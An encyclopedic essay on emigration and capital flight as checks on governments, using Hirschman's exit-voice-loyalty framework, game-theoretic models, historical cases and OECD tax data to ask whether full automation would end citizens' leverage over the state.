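# Emigration and capital flight as checks on governments that need their people less

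## Exit, voice and loyalty applied to states

Emigration and capital flight let people put themselves or their wealth beyond a government's reach without changing the government. Since the eighteenth century, political writers have argued that the mere possibility of such departures restrains rulers, because a ruler who treats people badly will have fewer subjects and less wealth to tax. Others have pointed out that the people who leave are often the ones who complained most, so emigration can make life easier for a bad government. Much of the scholarship on when each effect occurs uses the vocabulary of Albert O. Hirschman (1915–2012), a German-born American economist.

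### The framework of 1970

Hirschman introduced the terms in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, about how people respond when firms, organisations and states get worse. Someone who is unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for something better, which he called voice. He called an attachment that delays exit loyalty. For a country, exit means emigrating permanently or for a long time, or moving one's assets abroad, in response to the government's conduct. Voice means trying to change that conduct from within, by complaining, voting, protesting or lobbying.

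When a packaged food company lets the taste of its product slip, some buyers switch to another brand without complaining. Because the company depends on what buyers pay, their departure soon lowers its sales, and managers who want to stay in business have to find the fault and correct it. Economists know this mechanism well as competition. Looking back on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1978) wrote in *Exit, Voice, and the State* that economists had thought so highly of competition that they disregarded voice, while political scientists, interested in participation and protest, had neglected exit.

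Falling sales show that something is wrong but seldom show what it is. In an article first published in 1974 that shares the title of his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1980) contrasted the detail of a complaint with the “bareness and blankness of silent exit”. If several brands are equally bad, sales may not fall at all, because disappointed buyers switch among them and each company gains customers as fast as it loses them. No manager then learns that anyone is dissatisfied. Buyers respond to poor taste by switching products, but a health hazard in the same product makes them complain, because safety is everybody's concern and some people find it worthwhile to fight for it.

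In the same article, Hirschman revised the book's assumptions about costs. The book had treated exit as nearly free unless loyalty stood in the way, and voice as costly because it takes time and effort, while people who make no effort share the benefit. The American protests after the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970 persuaded him that people sometimes want to take part for its own sake, which turns the cost of voice into a reward. He also conceded that exit can be costly. A manufacturer that has spent months training a supplier loses that investment if it switches to another. Emigrants face a similar loss, since the language, trade and acquaintances they spent years on may be worth much less abroad.

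Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* was an immediate success. Barry (1974), in *Review Article*, discussed it as an example of the "in" book and criticised its internal logic in detail. According to *Listen Closely*, a Public Books essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary, Hirschman conceived it in the optimistic 1960s and took for granted that firms and governments would heed people agitating for change. Firms have an obvious reason to do so, since they need their customers' money, but the reason for governments needs explaining.

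### Why a state differs from a firm

The 1970 book discussed states only briefly, mainly in relation to officials who resign over a policy. The 1978 article discussed the departure of ordinary people and of wealth, where the comparison between a state and a firm begins to fail.

A firm only loses money when a customer leaves, but a government that loses a citizen's taxes and work may also be spared a hostile vote, a critical newspaper column or a future rebellion. If the ruler cares more about losing the taxpayer, the departure alerts him to a problem and gives him a motive to fix it. If he cares more about being rid of the critic, the departure weakens his motive to reform, because the person most likely to press for change is now abroad. Writers on migration call this relief the safety valve. Unlike a firm, a government can also stop people from leaving.

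Hirschman drew his simplest illustrations from societies that have no state. He began with Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who in his *Discourse* on inequality imagined two people living in the wild who quarrel over a meal. They exchange a few blows, the winner eats, and the loser goes to look for food elsewhere. The quarrel ends there because nobody's pride is at stake and the loser can find food somewhere else. Where both conditions hold, quarrels stay small, and so do groups, since a serious disagreement ends with somebody leaving.

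Twentieth-century anthropologists described peoples who lived somewhat like this. Claude Lévi-Strauss reported in 1944 that Nambikuara families in central Brazil would leave a chief who demanded too much, kept too many women for himself or coped badly when food ran short, and would join a band they thought better managed. Among the Kayapó, also in central Brazil, Joan Bamberger found that the losing side in a formal duel had to leave the village. The Kayapó said the losers were too ashamed to stay, so pride played a larger part in their departures than Rousseau allowed. The Mbuti of the Central African rain forest, whom Colin Turnbull studied, moved camp about once a month, and people who were at odds used the move to separate.

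Hirschman argued that the regular practice of leaving kept a central authority from forming. The practice also reinforced itself. People who could always leave had little reason to develop ways of settling disagreements by argument, and voice stayed weak as a result. Individual bands formed and dissolved within months, but the general pattern lasted for generations.

It is much less clear whether all this moving made chiefs behave better, and Hirschman admitted that anthropologists had recorded little about it. He thought that when people left after a quarrel, those who remained were probably just satisfied, a reaction he summed up as “good riddance”. When families left because another band was better run, the band losing them had more reason to improve. His evidence that bands did improve is indirect. If the losing bands had never recovered, all the bands would in time have merged into one,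 and they did not. But he also offered another explanation for why they stayed separate, which is that a band may work badly above a certain size. The stateless societies are therefore better evidence that easy exit goes with weak authority than that it makes those in authority behave better.

Even the link with weak authority is conditional. Hirschman's examples come mostly from thinly populated forest and savannah, where a departing group could feed itself on unused land. H. J. Nieboer, and later the economist Evsey Domar, argued that the same abundance of land can lead to slavery or serfdom. Workers who could farm for themselves will not stay with a lord for low pay, so a lord who needs their labour keeps them by force. On this account, a ruler who needs people has a motive to keep them, but he may do so either by treating them well or by forcing them to stay.

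Some economists, including Milton Friedman, have praised “voting with one's feet” as a more efficient way than politics for people to get what they want. Hirschman objected that in modern societies income and wealth decide who can move, and that in the United States racial discrimination worsened this inequality and helped to ruin parts of the big cities. He thought the forest peoples came closer to the ideal but were no match for centralised societies without exit. He concluded that a state cannot exist if its citizens can leave with almost no difficulty and routinely do so whenever they are dissatisfied. Ireland and East Germany both feared mass emigration and acted to limit it, Ireland by changing its economic policy in the late 1950s and East Germany by building the Berlin Wall in 1961.

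In most countries, ordinary reluctance to leave keeps departures far below that level. Hirschman suggested that governments can strengthen this reluctance by supplying public goods, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for the rest. His examples include national prestige, a fairly equal distribution of income, a long record of staying out of wars, and respect for human rights. He added “understood complexity”, the pleasure of knowing one's way around the peculiarities of one's own country, which emigrants cannot take with them. When he first lived in Colombia, people would start their explanations of puzzling events by telling him that theirs was a very odd country, and they plainly enjoyed being the ones who understood it. Such attachments give voice more time to work before people leave, but they also allow a government to behave worse before it loses anyone.

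### Emigration, capital flight and their neighbours

Mass emigration is the departure of large numbers of people from a country, permanently or for a long time. It counts as exit in Hirschman's sense to the extent that people leave because of how the government treats them. The number of emigrants alone rarely shows this, since people also leave for wages, marriage or land. Hirschman supposed that emigrants were dissatisfied in some way with the society they were leaving. That is probably true, but a ruler who sees only the total cannot tell what they were dissatisfied with, just as a food company cannot tell from its sales figures what was wrong with the taste.

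Capital flight is a large and rapid movement of wealth out of a country to avoid its government's policies. A landowner who turns his estate into foreign bonds before a new tax takes effect is engaged in it, but a company that opens a factory abroad to be near its customers is not. Someone who moves his wealth abroad can stay to vote and lobby while his fortune is out of reach, using exit and voice together, which an emigrant can seldom do. Montesquieu and Adam Smith thought that the mobility of wealth made rulers more moderate. The emigration of highly trained people, or brain drain, lies between capital flight and mass migration, and Hirschman judged it closer to capital flight. In both brain drain and capital flight, a small number of departures can remove a great deal of value.

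Secession differs from emigration in that the group stays where it is and detaches itself, with its territory, from the larger body. Many of the splits that anthropologists have recorded in African societies without rulers were of this kind, and Hirschman set them aside to concentrate on cases in which people physically move away. A government may fear secession more than emigration, because emigrants leave the land behind, and a ruler who values the land more than its inhabitants may not much mind losing them. The monarchies of seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Europe fought long and mostly successfully against secession, while the growth of trade and finance, which they encouraged, was making it easier to move wealth abroad.

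People can also withdraw their support without leaving. In noncooperation, they withhold the help or obedience that a ruler relies on, usually together with others. Workers strike, taxpayers refuse to pay, and clerks stop carrying out orders. Like emigration, this deprives the ruler of something he was using, but the people involved remain within reach of his police and can resume work the day he gives way. Emigrants have escaped the police but have usually given up the chance of a quick settlement. The two overlap in protest emigration, in which a whole group leaves to put pressure on a ruler and often offers to return if he meets its terms.

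### Turgot's expectation of 1778

Anne Robert Jacques Turgot, who had directed Louis XVI's finances until the king dismissed him in May 1776, described America as a refuge for the oppressed of all nations. He was writing on 22 March 1778 to Richard Price, a dissenting minister in London who sympathised with the American rebels. Turgot predicted that the ease with which people could use this refuge to escape bad legislation “will force the government to be just and to become more and more ...” (English version from *A Sketch of Anne Robert Jacques Turgot*, 1899). Two centuries later, Hirschman quoted the passage and observed that Turgot was treating a state that loses citizens like a firm that loses customers.

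Turgot asked Price to keep the letter confidential and not to answer in detail by post, because officials would certainly open the reply and find Turgot too great a friend of liberty for a minister, even a disgraced one. Voice was evidently risky in France for a man who had recently held one of the kingdom's highest offices. Price's *Observations on the Importance of the American Revolution* nevertheless included a translation of the letter, titled *A Letter from M. Turgot, late comptroller-general of the finances of France*.

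The prediction depends on several conditions that Turgot did not spell out. Enough people must be able to reach the refuge and live better there than at home, which is one reason to take seriously his warning, in the same letter, that America must not become an image of Europe. The ruler must connect the departures with his own conduct, find reform easier than closing the ports, and mind losing the people. On the last condition, the letter contains little more than a general remark that a despot's own interests always check him.

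The French crown depended on its peasants for money and labour. They paid the *taille*, a tax from which their superiors in rank and wealth were exempt, and owed the *corvée*, unpaid work on the roads. One estimate in the *Sketch* puts total taxes at four-fifths of a peasant proprietor's income. When Turgot took charge of the finances, he reminded the king that royal revenue came from people the crown already overtaxed. If many of them sailed for America, the crown would lose money and labour, so the king had a reason to treat them better, or at least to stop them from leaving.

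The threat of losing taxpayers does not restrain a ruler who gets his money elsewhere. Some governments already draw most of their income from oil, and some writers expect machines to one day do practically all paid work more cheaply than people. If a government's income no longer comes from human work, what does it still lose when people leave?

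## When a threat to leave restrains a government

Turgot expected kings to govern better once their subjects could sail for America, but he did not ask how much a king must want to keep his subjects before he changes his ways. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) addresses this question by turning Hirschman's framework into a game, a mathematical description of what each side can do, in what order, and what each gets from every possible outcome. In this game, a government gives way only to people who have somewhere better to go and whose staying it values more than what it took from them.

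### The game, move by move

Before the game starts, a government has taken a benefit from a citizen, perhaps by raising her taxes, cutting a service or removing a civil right. Clark and colleagues set the value of this benefit at 1 for both her and the government, and measure every other quantity against it.

The citizen moves first. She can leave and receive E, her exit payoff, which reflects how well she can live elsewhere. She can stay and accept the loss, for a payoff of 0. Clark and colleagues call this loyalty, although their loyal citizens feel no particular attachment and stay silent because they have no better option. Or she can use voice, at a cost c that covers her time, effort and any punishment she risks. The government then either returns the benefit or ignores her, and if it ignores her, she decides again whether to leave or stay.

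The government keeps the benefit unless it chooses to return it, and it gains L whenever the resident stays. L stands for everything that makes her valuable to the government, such as her future taxes and investment and any political support she may give. The game can end in five ways.

| Ending | Citizen receives | Government receives |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays silent | 0 | 1 + L |
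| She complains and the government returns the benefit | 1 − c | L |
| She complains, the government ignores her, she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She complains, the government ignores her, she stays | −c | 1 + L |

Working backwards from the last decision shows what the two sides will do. Whatever the citizen lost by complaining no longer affects her final choice, so she leaves only if E is greater than 0, in which case she has what Clark and colleagues call a credible exit threat. The government can foresee her choice. If E is 0 or less, she will stay regardless, so the government does better by ignoring her and getting 1 + L instead of L. If E is greater than 0, she will leave if ignored, so the government must choose between keeping the benefit, worth 1, and keeping the citizen, worth L. It returns the benefit only if L is greater than 1, in which case it is dependent on her. If L is 1 or less,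 it is autonomous.

The citizen can foresee all this too, so she complains only when a complaint will work and will leave her at least as well off as moving abroad. The second condition requires that E, the value of her life abroad, be no greater than 1 − c. If E is higher, she leaves without complaining, even though a complaint would have succeeded. Clark and colleagues offer this as a reason why wealthy people under repressive regimes often go abroad when they could have forced the government to back down.

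In Clark and colleagues' game-theoretic model, a complaint works because the government knows that the person making it will otherwise leave, and a person who cannot leave has no reason to complain. They think Hirschman had the logic backwards when he wrote in 1970 that people often decide whether to leave based on how well voice, or complaining, is likely to work.

The values of E and L are specific to a person or group and the government they face, so the same government can depend on some citizens and be autonomous from the rest. Between 1876 and 1929, Mexican governments looked after the industries that used sophisticated technology, whose skilled people could take their abilities elsewhere, and preyed on the general population.

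Clark and colleagues also use the word exit more broadly than Hirschman did when he wrote about states. They include voting against the incumbent, abstaining, working less and sending one's child to a private school. Someone who cannot emigrate may still have an E above 0 if there is another party she would rather vote for. Their conclusion that people without an exit have no influence therefore does not directly apply to people who cannot emigrate.

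### Why a dependent government does not take in the first place

A government has little reason to take a benefit it will have to return. Clark and colleagues therefore add an opening move in which the government decides whether to take the benefit. If it doesn't, the citizen keeps the benefit, worth 1, and the government receives L. If it does, the earlier game follows, except that a complaint now also lowers the government's payoff. They assume E is below 1, because a citizen who would be better off abroad even with the benefit would leave anyway.

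The government now refrains exactly when E is above 0 and L is above 1. When both conditions hold, taking the benefit would lead to a protest and then a climbdown if the citizen would complain, and would leave the government with 1 if she would leave without complaining. Both outcomes are worse for the government than the L it gets by refraining. The cost of complaining, which decided between protest and departure in the shorter game, therefore no longer affects whether the government refrains. An autonomous government takes the benefit from everyone, and the people who can leave do so.

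When a threat to leave works, nobody protests or emigrates, so its effect is hard to observe. Clark and colleagues give the example of the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family that reportedly controlled 40 per cent of the country's stock market in the late 1990s and whose Latin motto means "to be, not to be seen". A researcher counting emigrants and demonstrations would find none in a country whose government treats its people well for fear of losing them, and would find few protests in a country whose people cannot leave. The silence of people who cannot leave also does not show whether their government needs them, because governments ignore such people whether or not they depend on them. Clark and colleagues think that observers misjudged East Germany in this way before 1989.

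People sometimes protest in vain, which could not happen if each side knew everything about the other. Clark and colleagues explain this by supposing that the citizen has mistaken an autonomous government for a dependent one. Uncertainty on the government's side can help people who have nowhere to go. If a dependent government cannot tell them from people who could leave, it may give way to both, provided it thinks the threat is likely enough to be real. Citizens' doubts about the government do not help it in the same way, because some who would have complained to a government they knew to be dependent will leave rather than risk complaining.

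### A worked example

Suppose a government could seize a plot of land worth 10 from a resident, and expects taxes and work worth 25 from her if she stays, so L = 25/10 = 2.5. She has an offer of a home abroad that is better than staying without the land, so E is above 0. The government would gain 10 by seizing the land but lose the 25 it expects from her, so it leaves the land alone.

If employers no longer want her work, her worth to the government falls to 4 and L falls to 0.4. The government prefers 10 to 4, so it seizes the land. Her offer from abroad is as good as before and still lets her escape, but it no longer protects her at home.

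Suppose next that she also costs the government 6 to support, through a pension or medical care, for example. Her net value to the government is 4 − 6 = −2, and L is −0.2. Allowing a negative L extends the game, since Clark and colleagues assume throughout that L is above 0.

| What the government receives if it | She is worth 25 (L = 2.5) | She is worth 4 (L = 0.4) | She is worth 4 and costs 6 (L = −0.2) |
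|---|---|---|---|
| leaves her the land | 25 | 4 | −2 |
| seizes the land and she leaves | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| seizes the land and she stays | 35 | 14 | 8 |

As long as L is above 0, the government would gain most by seizing the land and keeping her in the country, so it has a motive to close the border. The motive is strongest when she is worth 25, as it was for the lords Domar described, who held workers by force because they needed them. When L is negative, the government does best if she leaves, so threatening to leave doesn't help her, and the government may try to make her go if she wants to stay.

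### When the government takes a tax

In the example, her worth fell from 25 to 4 while the land stayed worth 10. The fall in L depends largely on that assumption, because L is a ratio. If what the government could take had shrunk in the same proportion, to 1.6, L would still be 2.5. Revenue from a tax on earnings does shrink in this way.

Clark and colleagues modeled this threat for taxation. A citizen earns a yearly income Y from her assets and has always paid a low tax rate, τL. The government raises the rate to τH. She can object, and if the government ignores her, she can move her assets out. Moving them takes a year, so the government collects the high tax once and nothing afterwards. If it gives way, it collects the low tax every year. Their example is an investor, but the arithmetic is the same for a wage earner who emigrates.

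How the government chooses depends on its discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much it values a sum due next year compared with the same sum now. The low tax, collected every year for good, is worth τL·Y + δ·τL·Y + δ²·τL·Y and so on, which adds up to τL·Y / (1 − δ). The high tax collected once is worth τH·Y. The government gives way if the stream is worth at least as much as the single payment, which after rearranging means

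δ ≥ 1 − τL / τH.

A government choosing between taxing a worker at a low rate for good and taxing her at a high rate once before she leaves will make the same choice whatever her income, because both sums are proportional to it. If the low rate is 20 per cent and the high rate is 50 per cent, the government keeps the tax low when its discount factor is at least 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a worker who earns 100 each period, the low tax for good is worth 200 and the high tax once is worth 50. If her earnings fall to 10, the two sums are 20 and 5, and the government still prefers to keep her.

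Lower earnings alone therefore do not end a taxpayer's leverage, but they reduce the tax revenue at stake, to zero if she earns nothing. Her threat to leave must also remain credible, which in the tax game means that she could get more elsewhere than the (1 − τH)·Y the high tax leaves her. A fall in her earnings at home makes this condition easier to meet if her prospects abroad do not fall, and has no clear effect if they do.

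She can lose her leverage if the government gains something from mistreating her that does not depend on what she earns. The tax game of Clark and colleagues contains no such gain, but suppose the government could also seize her land, worth 30, in the year it imposes the high tax. When she earns 100, restraint is worth 200 to the government, while the high tax and the land are worth 50 + 30, so it leaves her alone. When she earns 10, restraint is worth 20 and the alternative is worth 5 + 30, so it imposes the high tax and seizes the land. With these tax rates and this discount factor, the government stops restraining itself when her income falls below 20.

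Land is only one such gain. A ruler may value being rid of a critic, or no longer having to consult her, whatever her income. He may also save money when she leaves. If she has an income of 10, she pays only 2 a year under the low tax. If she also uses services that cost 3 a year, the saving on those services from next year onwards is worth 27 to a government with a discount factor of 0.9. The argument that a fall in the value of human work would end the leverage of ordinary people also depends on gains like these.

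Clark and colleagues discuss a common explanation of why rulers accept elections and parliaments when they could simply treat useful people well. People who suspect that a ruler will need them less in future have no reason to trust his promises, and may move their assets out now. A ruler who needs their investment today can reassure them by accepting institutions that will bind him later. On this account, institutions that people win while a government depends on them may go on restraining it after it no longer does. Clark and colleagues apply the same reasoning to oil revenue, which they expect to do more to prevent democracy than to undo it.

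### Bargaining over how much to give

Clark and colleagues allow a government only two choices, to keep the benefit or return it. Gehlbach's earlier *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006) describes a game in which leaders and citizens can divide the gains in any proportion. A policy x, anywhere between 0 and 1, gives citizens x and leaders 1 − x. If the citizens leave, they receive qC and the leaders receive qL. Gehlbach assumes that these two add up to less than 1, so there is always some policy that both sides prefer to a departure.

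Citizens first decide whether to organise, which lowers their payoff by w. If they do not, the leaders make a single offer of qC, the least that will keep people from leaving. If they organise, the two sides bargain and split evenly whatever they gain by staying together, which gives the citizens (1 + qC − qL) / 2. Suppose that citizens would get 0.3 abroad (qC) and leaders would be left with 0.1 (qL). Unorganised citizens receive 0.3 and organised ones 0.6 before subtracting w, so they will organise if w is less than 0.3.

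Suppose that the leaders come to need their people less, and would be left with 0.5 if everyone went. Organised citizens now receive only 0.4, so organising is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.1. If the true cost is 0.2, they stop organising, and the policy drops from 0.6 to 0.3. Gehlbach gives a possible example from Russia in the 1990s, where workers often accepted long delays in their pay without striking. The arrears were worst at firms that dominated the local labour market and had little to fear if workers quit, so workers could expect little from collective bargaining.

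Disorganised citizens, by contrast, keep receiving 0.3 as the leaders' dependence on them declines, because the leaders would still rather give them that than lose them. Once the leaders would have more than 0.7 without these citizens, they would prefer to let them leave, but Gehlbach rules this case out by assumption. His game therefore suggests that as a government needs its people less, the gains from organising shrink steadily, while the protection from being able to leave lasts for some time and then disappears all at once.

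In Gehlbach's game, a better life abroad makes people less inclined to organise, because disorganised citizens gain the whole of any improvement in the value of leaving (qC) and organised ones gain only half. Leaders always want to make organising harder, but they may hesitate to close the border. Closing it lets them offer people less, but also makes people more likely to organise. The attachments to home that Hirschman describes also lower qC, with the same two effects.

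### Whether people with no way out have influence

Neither game covers in detail how people come to organise. Clark and colleagues set the problem aside, and Gehlbach reduces it to a single measure of difficulty. In *Taking Voice Seriously* (2022), Schoppa argued that this omission leads these scholars to underestimate the power of people who cannot leave. He agrees that people have power when leaving is easy, but argues that they can also have power when leaving is very hard, because they then have a strong reason to act together.

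One of his examples comes from the political scientist Luis Medina, who imagined a dictator wondering whether he can safely quintuple water fees. Everyone needs water, and nobody can escape the fee by acting alone. A few people protest, others see them and join, and once enough have joined, protesting looks useful and fairly safe. People who cannot easily move are also more likely to know their neighbours well, which makes it easier to get them to protest.

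Protest can restrain a ruler well before it threatens to topple him, because he does not know how much people will bear. Schoppa imagines a dictator who doubles a fee, then triples it, and pulls back when he sees people beginning to organise. In Clark, Golder and Golder's main game, by contrast, the government already knows everything, so it learns nothing from a complaint.

Schoppa concludes that governments respond most when leaving is either easy or impossible, and least when it is moderately difficult. In between, too few people leave to worry the government, but the option of leaving still makes people less willing to organise. He applies this to school vouchers, which let parents spend public money at a private school. Many parents may find only one or two alternatives within reach, and if only a few leave, the public school may lose its most demanding parents without improving. He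 based this pattern on reasoning about collective action rather than estimating it from data, and he calls for experiments and observational studies to test it.

Bednar (2006), in *Valuing Exit Options*, also found that middling exit options can do harm, but for a different reason. She studied federations, whose member governments enforce the rules by threatening to retaliate against one another, for example with trade barriers. Retaliation hurts every member while it lasts. A member that could do tolerably well outside the union would leave rather than endure it, so the members can threaten only mild retaliation, and they break the rules more often. All of them then get less from the union than if leaving were impossible. Exit raises the members' welfare only when it is better than a well-run union. Bednar's members are equals who police one another, unlike citizens facing a ruler, but citizens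 who rely on one another to keep up a strike might face the same difficulty if some could go abroad.

Schoppa's objection is strongest where rulers want something that angry people can deny them. He concedes that if rulers and protesters have strictly opposed interests and the ruler knows everything, protest works only if protesters can threaten to withdraw their support, by voting or rebelling. The rulers in his examples want future revenue, peace or re-election. A ruler who wanted none of these could learn from a protest how people felt and still ignore it.

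The longer game of Clark and colleagues understates what people can do by staying. In the game, protest harms the government equally whether or not the government gives way, so protesters cannot offer to stop in return for a concession, as real strikers and demonstrators often do. An autonomous government with no interest in keeping people might still make concessions to end a blockade.

### Early rulers and people who could move away

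*The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (Stasavage, 2020) uses historical evidence to study what it calls early democracy, in which a ruler governs together with a council or assembly whose members do not owe their places to him. Stasavage, a political scientist at New York University, thinks it was more likely where communities were small, where rulers did not know how much people were producing, and where rulers needed their people more than the people needed them. In an interview with the podcast Democracy Paradox, *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline* (2021), he described chiefs in parts of precolonial Africa where land was plentiful, who always had to reckon with people moving away and settling elsewhere.

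Stasavage tested the idea with data on Native American groups, using population density as a rough measure of how hard it was to move. Where there was less than one person for every five square miles, about 40 per cent of groups had councils. He supposes that people this scattered found it difficult to meet. Between that density and one person per square mile, more than three-quarters of groups had councils. The share then fell as density rose, and no group with more than 25 people per square mile had a council.

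Two regions of North America fit the same pattern. The Huron of the north-east governed themselves through councils and moved their villages every ten to forty years. The Mississippian societies of the south-east farmed rich river valleys surrounded by land less suited to their farming, so a family that disliked its ruler had few places to go. Archaeologists find much stronger signs of hierarchy among the Mississippians than among the Huron.

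Rulers' need for soldiers seems to have mattered as well. In a worldwide sample of societies, those that gave warriors great prestige were about twice as likely to have councils as those that gave them none. Stasavage regards the prestige and the councils as parts of a bargain between rulers and warriors, and does not think that one produced the other. He says that rulers offered political rights when they could not force people to fight.

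These correlations cannot isolate the effect of being able to leave. Dense populations also tend to farm intensively, and Stasavage thinks this made it easier for officials to measure and tax production, and so to rule without a council. Rulers may also have consulted people to get information. Ahmed and Stasavage (2020), in *Origins of Early Democracy*, found councils associated with land whose suitability for farming varied from place to place. They argue that rulers there used councils to find out how much tax people could bear. A ruler who needs this information still depends on his people, but he may consult them even if they have nowhere to go.

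Needing people was not enough to make rulers share power. Some rulers built a bureaucracy whose officials could assess the harvest, collect taxes and conscript soldiers without anyone's consent. The autocrats of ancient China and Egypt needed farmers as much as any Huron chief did, but unlike the chief, they could force people to contribute. Every ruler in the early societies Stasavage studies needed farmers and soldiers, so these cases are only indirect evidence of what a ruler who needed neither would do.

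### The argument about automation

The argument that threats to leave will lose their force is about full automation, a hypothetical future in which machines do nearly all paid work.

1. The possibility that people will leave restrains a government only if the government is dependent on them.
2. Governments are dependent on ordinary people mainly because of their work, their taxes and their service as soldiers.
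3. Full automation would remove the need for all three, since machines would do the work and the fighting, and revenue would come from what the machines produce.
4. Under full automation, therefore, the possibility that ordinary people will leave would no longer restrain governments.

Clark, Golder and Golder's result supports the claim that a threat to leave does not restrain a government that doesn't depend on the people making it. Schoppa does not dispute this. He objects to a stronger conclusion that people sometimes draw, that ordinary citizens would then have no influence at all. They might still vote, if elections continue, or join others in a blockade.

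The list of things governments need from people is more open to doubt. Clark and colleagues include political support in L, and a government that must win elections may value its supporters' staying long after it has stopped needing their taxes. The word "mainly" also leaves room for other needs, whose value might be small but not negligible. The conclusion follows only if that remaining value is no more than what the government could gain by mistreating people. In the tax game, falling earnings alone do not bring this about, so the argument also requires that the government want people's land, freedom to act as it likes, or the money it spends on them. The claim about machines is a forecast, and it would be wrong for any country that still needed human soldiers or taxed human earnings.

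Even when a government badly needs its people, their threat to leave restrains it only if they have somewhere better to go. The villagers who could walk away from an African chief needed only unoccupied land. Emigrants today need another government to admit them, and it may ask what they can contribute. If machines have made a person's work worthless at home, they have probably made it worthless in the country she hopes to enter, so the same change that stopped her government from minding whether she left could also reduce her prospects abroad.

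## What a government loses when people leave

In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, a threat to leave restrains a government only if L, the value of keeping the person, is above 1. That value includes taxes, work, military service and votes. A government also gains when people leave, because emigrants stop using public services and often send money home. Full automation would affect each of these losses and gains differently.

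### Taxes on work

Governments in rich countries still get around half of their tax revenue from what people earn. In 2023, personal income tax supplied 23.7 per cent of tax revenue in the average member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly industrialised countries, and social security contributions supplied 25.5 per cent. These are the latest final figures for all members, from the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025).

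| Share of tax revenue in 2023, per cent | Personal income tax | Social security contributions | Corporate income tax | Taxes on consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD average | 23.7 | 25.5 | 11.9 | 31.3 |
| Germany | 26.4 | 38.4 | 6.0 | 26.7 |
| United States | 40.0 | 23.5 | 8.6 | 16.6 |
| Ireland | 31.1 | 15.6 | 21.5 | 26.2 |
| Norway | 23.0 | 22.2 | 28.8 | 23.0 |
| Colombia | 7.0 | 7.3 | 32.4 | 39.5 |

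Germany relies most on the first two taxes and Colombia least. Norway's high corporate share comes largely from oil and gas companies.

Personal income tax falls on dividends, rents, pensions and the profits of the self-employed as well as on wages. In a companion chapter, the OECD (2025) estimated the share that comes from wages in 29 countries, mostly using samples of tax returns. Wages were the largest source in all 29, supplying 60 to 80 per cent of the tax in 15 countries, more than 80 per cent in nine, and 40 to 60 per cent in five. If the share in the average OECD member is about 70 per cent, wage taxes and social security contributions together make up roughly 42 per cent of all tax revenue.

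The loss per worker is also large. According to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026), taxes and contributions minus cash benefits came to 35.1 per cent of the cost of employing a single person on the average wage in 2025. If an employer spends 60,000 a year on such a worker, her government loses about 21,000 a year when she emigrates, plus the tax on what she buys.

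Full automation would remove this loss, because people without wages pay no tax on them. Recent tax data show only faint signs of this change. The OECD (2025), in a summary of the same research, reported that the share of personal income tax that came from wages fell in most of the countries studied between 2011 and 2023, while the shares from capital and self-employment rose. But personal income tax grew from about 22 to nearly 24 per cent of tax revenue over those years. Social security contributions were 8.6 per cent of national income in 2010 and 8.8 per cent in 2023. Taxes on company profits rose faster, from 2.7 to 3.8 per cent.

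Ireland has moved further than most countries toward revenue that depends less on its residents. Its corporation tax receipts grew nearly fivefold in ten years, to almost €33 billion in 2025, compared with almost €37 billion from income tax, according to The Irish Times' *State's total tax revenue has doubled since 2015* (2026). Foreign multinationals pay much of the corporation tax, and their profits depend only partly on how many people live in Ireland. Even so, income tax and social insurance together brought in some €22 billion more than corporation tax.

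Governments also have income besides taxes. In the European Union, taxes supplied 87.9 per cent of government revenue in 2025, according to Eurostat figures in a Croatian news report, N1's *Hrvatska u samom vrhu EU-a po rastu poreznih prihoda* (2026). The rest includes fees, property income and the profits of state companies, some of which a government would keep even if many of its people left.

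### Taxes on what people spend

Value added tax and other taxes on consumption supply 31.3 per cent of tax revenue in the average OECD country. An emigrant shops abroad, so her old government loses the tax on her spending too. At present most people pay these taxes out of their earnings, or out of pensions that other people's earnings fund.

In a fully automated economy, someone who owns nothing would spend only what the government or a relative gave her. Suppose the government pays her 8,000 a year and charges a 20 per cent value added tax. If she spends all of it on taxed goods, the government collects 1,333 in tax and is still 6,667 out of pocket. Her spending therefore gives the treasury no reason to keep her, though it may give one to the supermarkets and landlords she pays. The government would still gain from taxing the spending of people with their own income. Automation would thus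 weaken consumption taxes as a reason to keep people, and remove that reason entirely for those who live on public money.

Some governments already tax money they have paid out. Pensions and social benefits are the source of 29.6 per cent of personal income tax in Italy and 25 per cent in Denmark. Much of this is the state taking back part of its own spending, so these figures overstate what the government would lose if a pensioner left.

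### Work and scarce skills

Besides tax revenue, a country loses the work of people who leave. Governments mind this less when they have workers to spare. European governments had long forbidden emigration, but in the nineteenth century they let people leave in enormous numbers. Hirschman explained that population was growing fast and that emigration never seemed to leave expanding industries short of workers. Under full automation, machines would do the work in every country, so governments would no longer have this reason to keep people.

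Small countries are more vulnerable to losing skilled people. A large country can easily absorb a few thousand engineers from a small neighbour, but those may be all the engineers the neighbour has. Governments already compete for such people. In 2025, several OECD members introduced tax measures to attract and keep highly skilled workers, wealthy people and their own nationals living abroad, according to DevelopmentAid's *Governments advance tax reforms in 2025 as fiscal pressures mount*.

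Scarce skills would probably lose their value later than ordinary labour, and unevenly. While machines can do most but not all jobs, the few people who can do the rest, including those who build and repair the machines, may be worth more to their government than ever. The government could treat them very well and everyone else badly, much as Mexican governments once looked after the industries that used advanced technology. Governments would still lose valuable skills to emigration until machines could do every job.

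### Concessions or force

Ireland and East Germany both lost large numbers of people in the 1950s to a richer neighbour that spoke their language, but responded in opposite ways.

Irish emigration reached about 15 per thousand residents a year between 1956 and 1961, the highest rate in a century. At that rate a country loses about 7 per cent of its people in five years, apart from births and deaths. People had long called emigration a safety valve, but by the late 1950s they were comparing the country to a bleeding haemophiliac. Emigration became an issue in a parliamentary election for the first time, and in 1958 a national economic plan intended to reduce it passed without opposition. The plan attracted foreign capital and encouraged industry. Emigration fell considerably in the 1960s, though Hirschman left open how much of the fall was due to the plan and how much to Britain's growing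 economic troubles, which left less work for migrants there.

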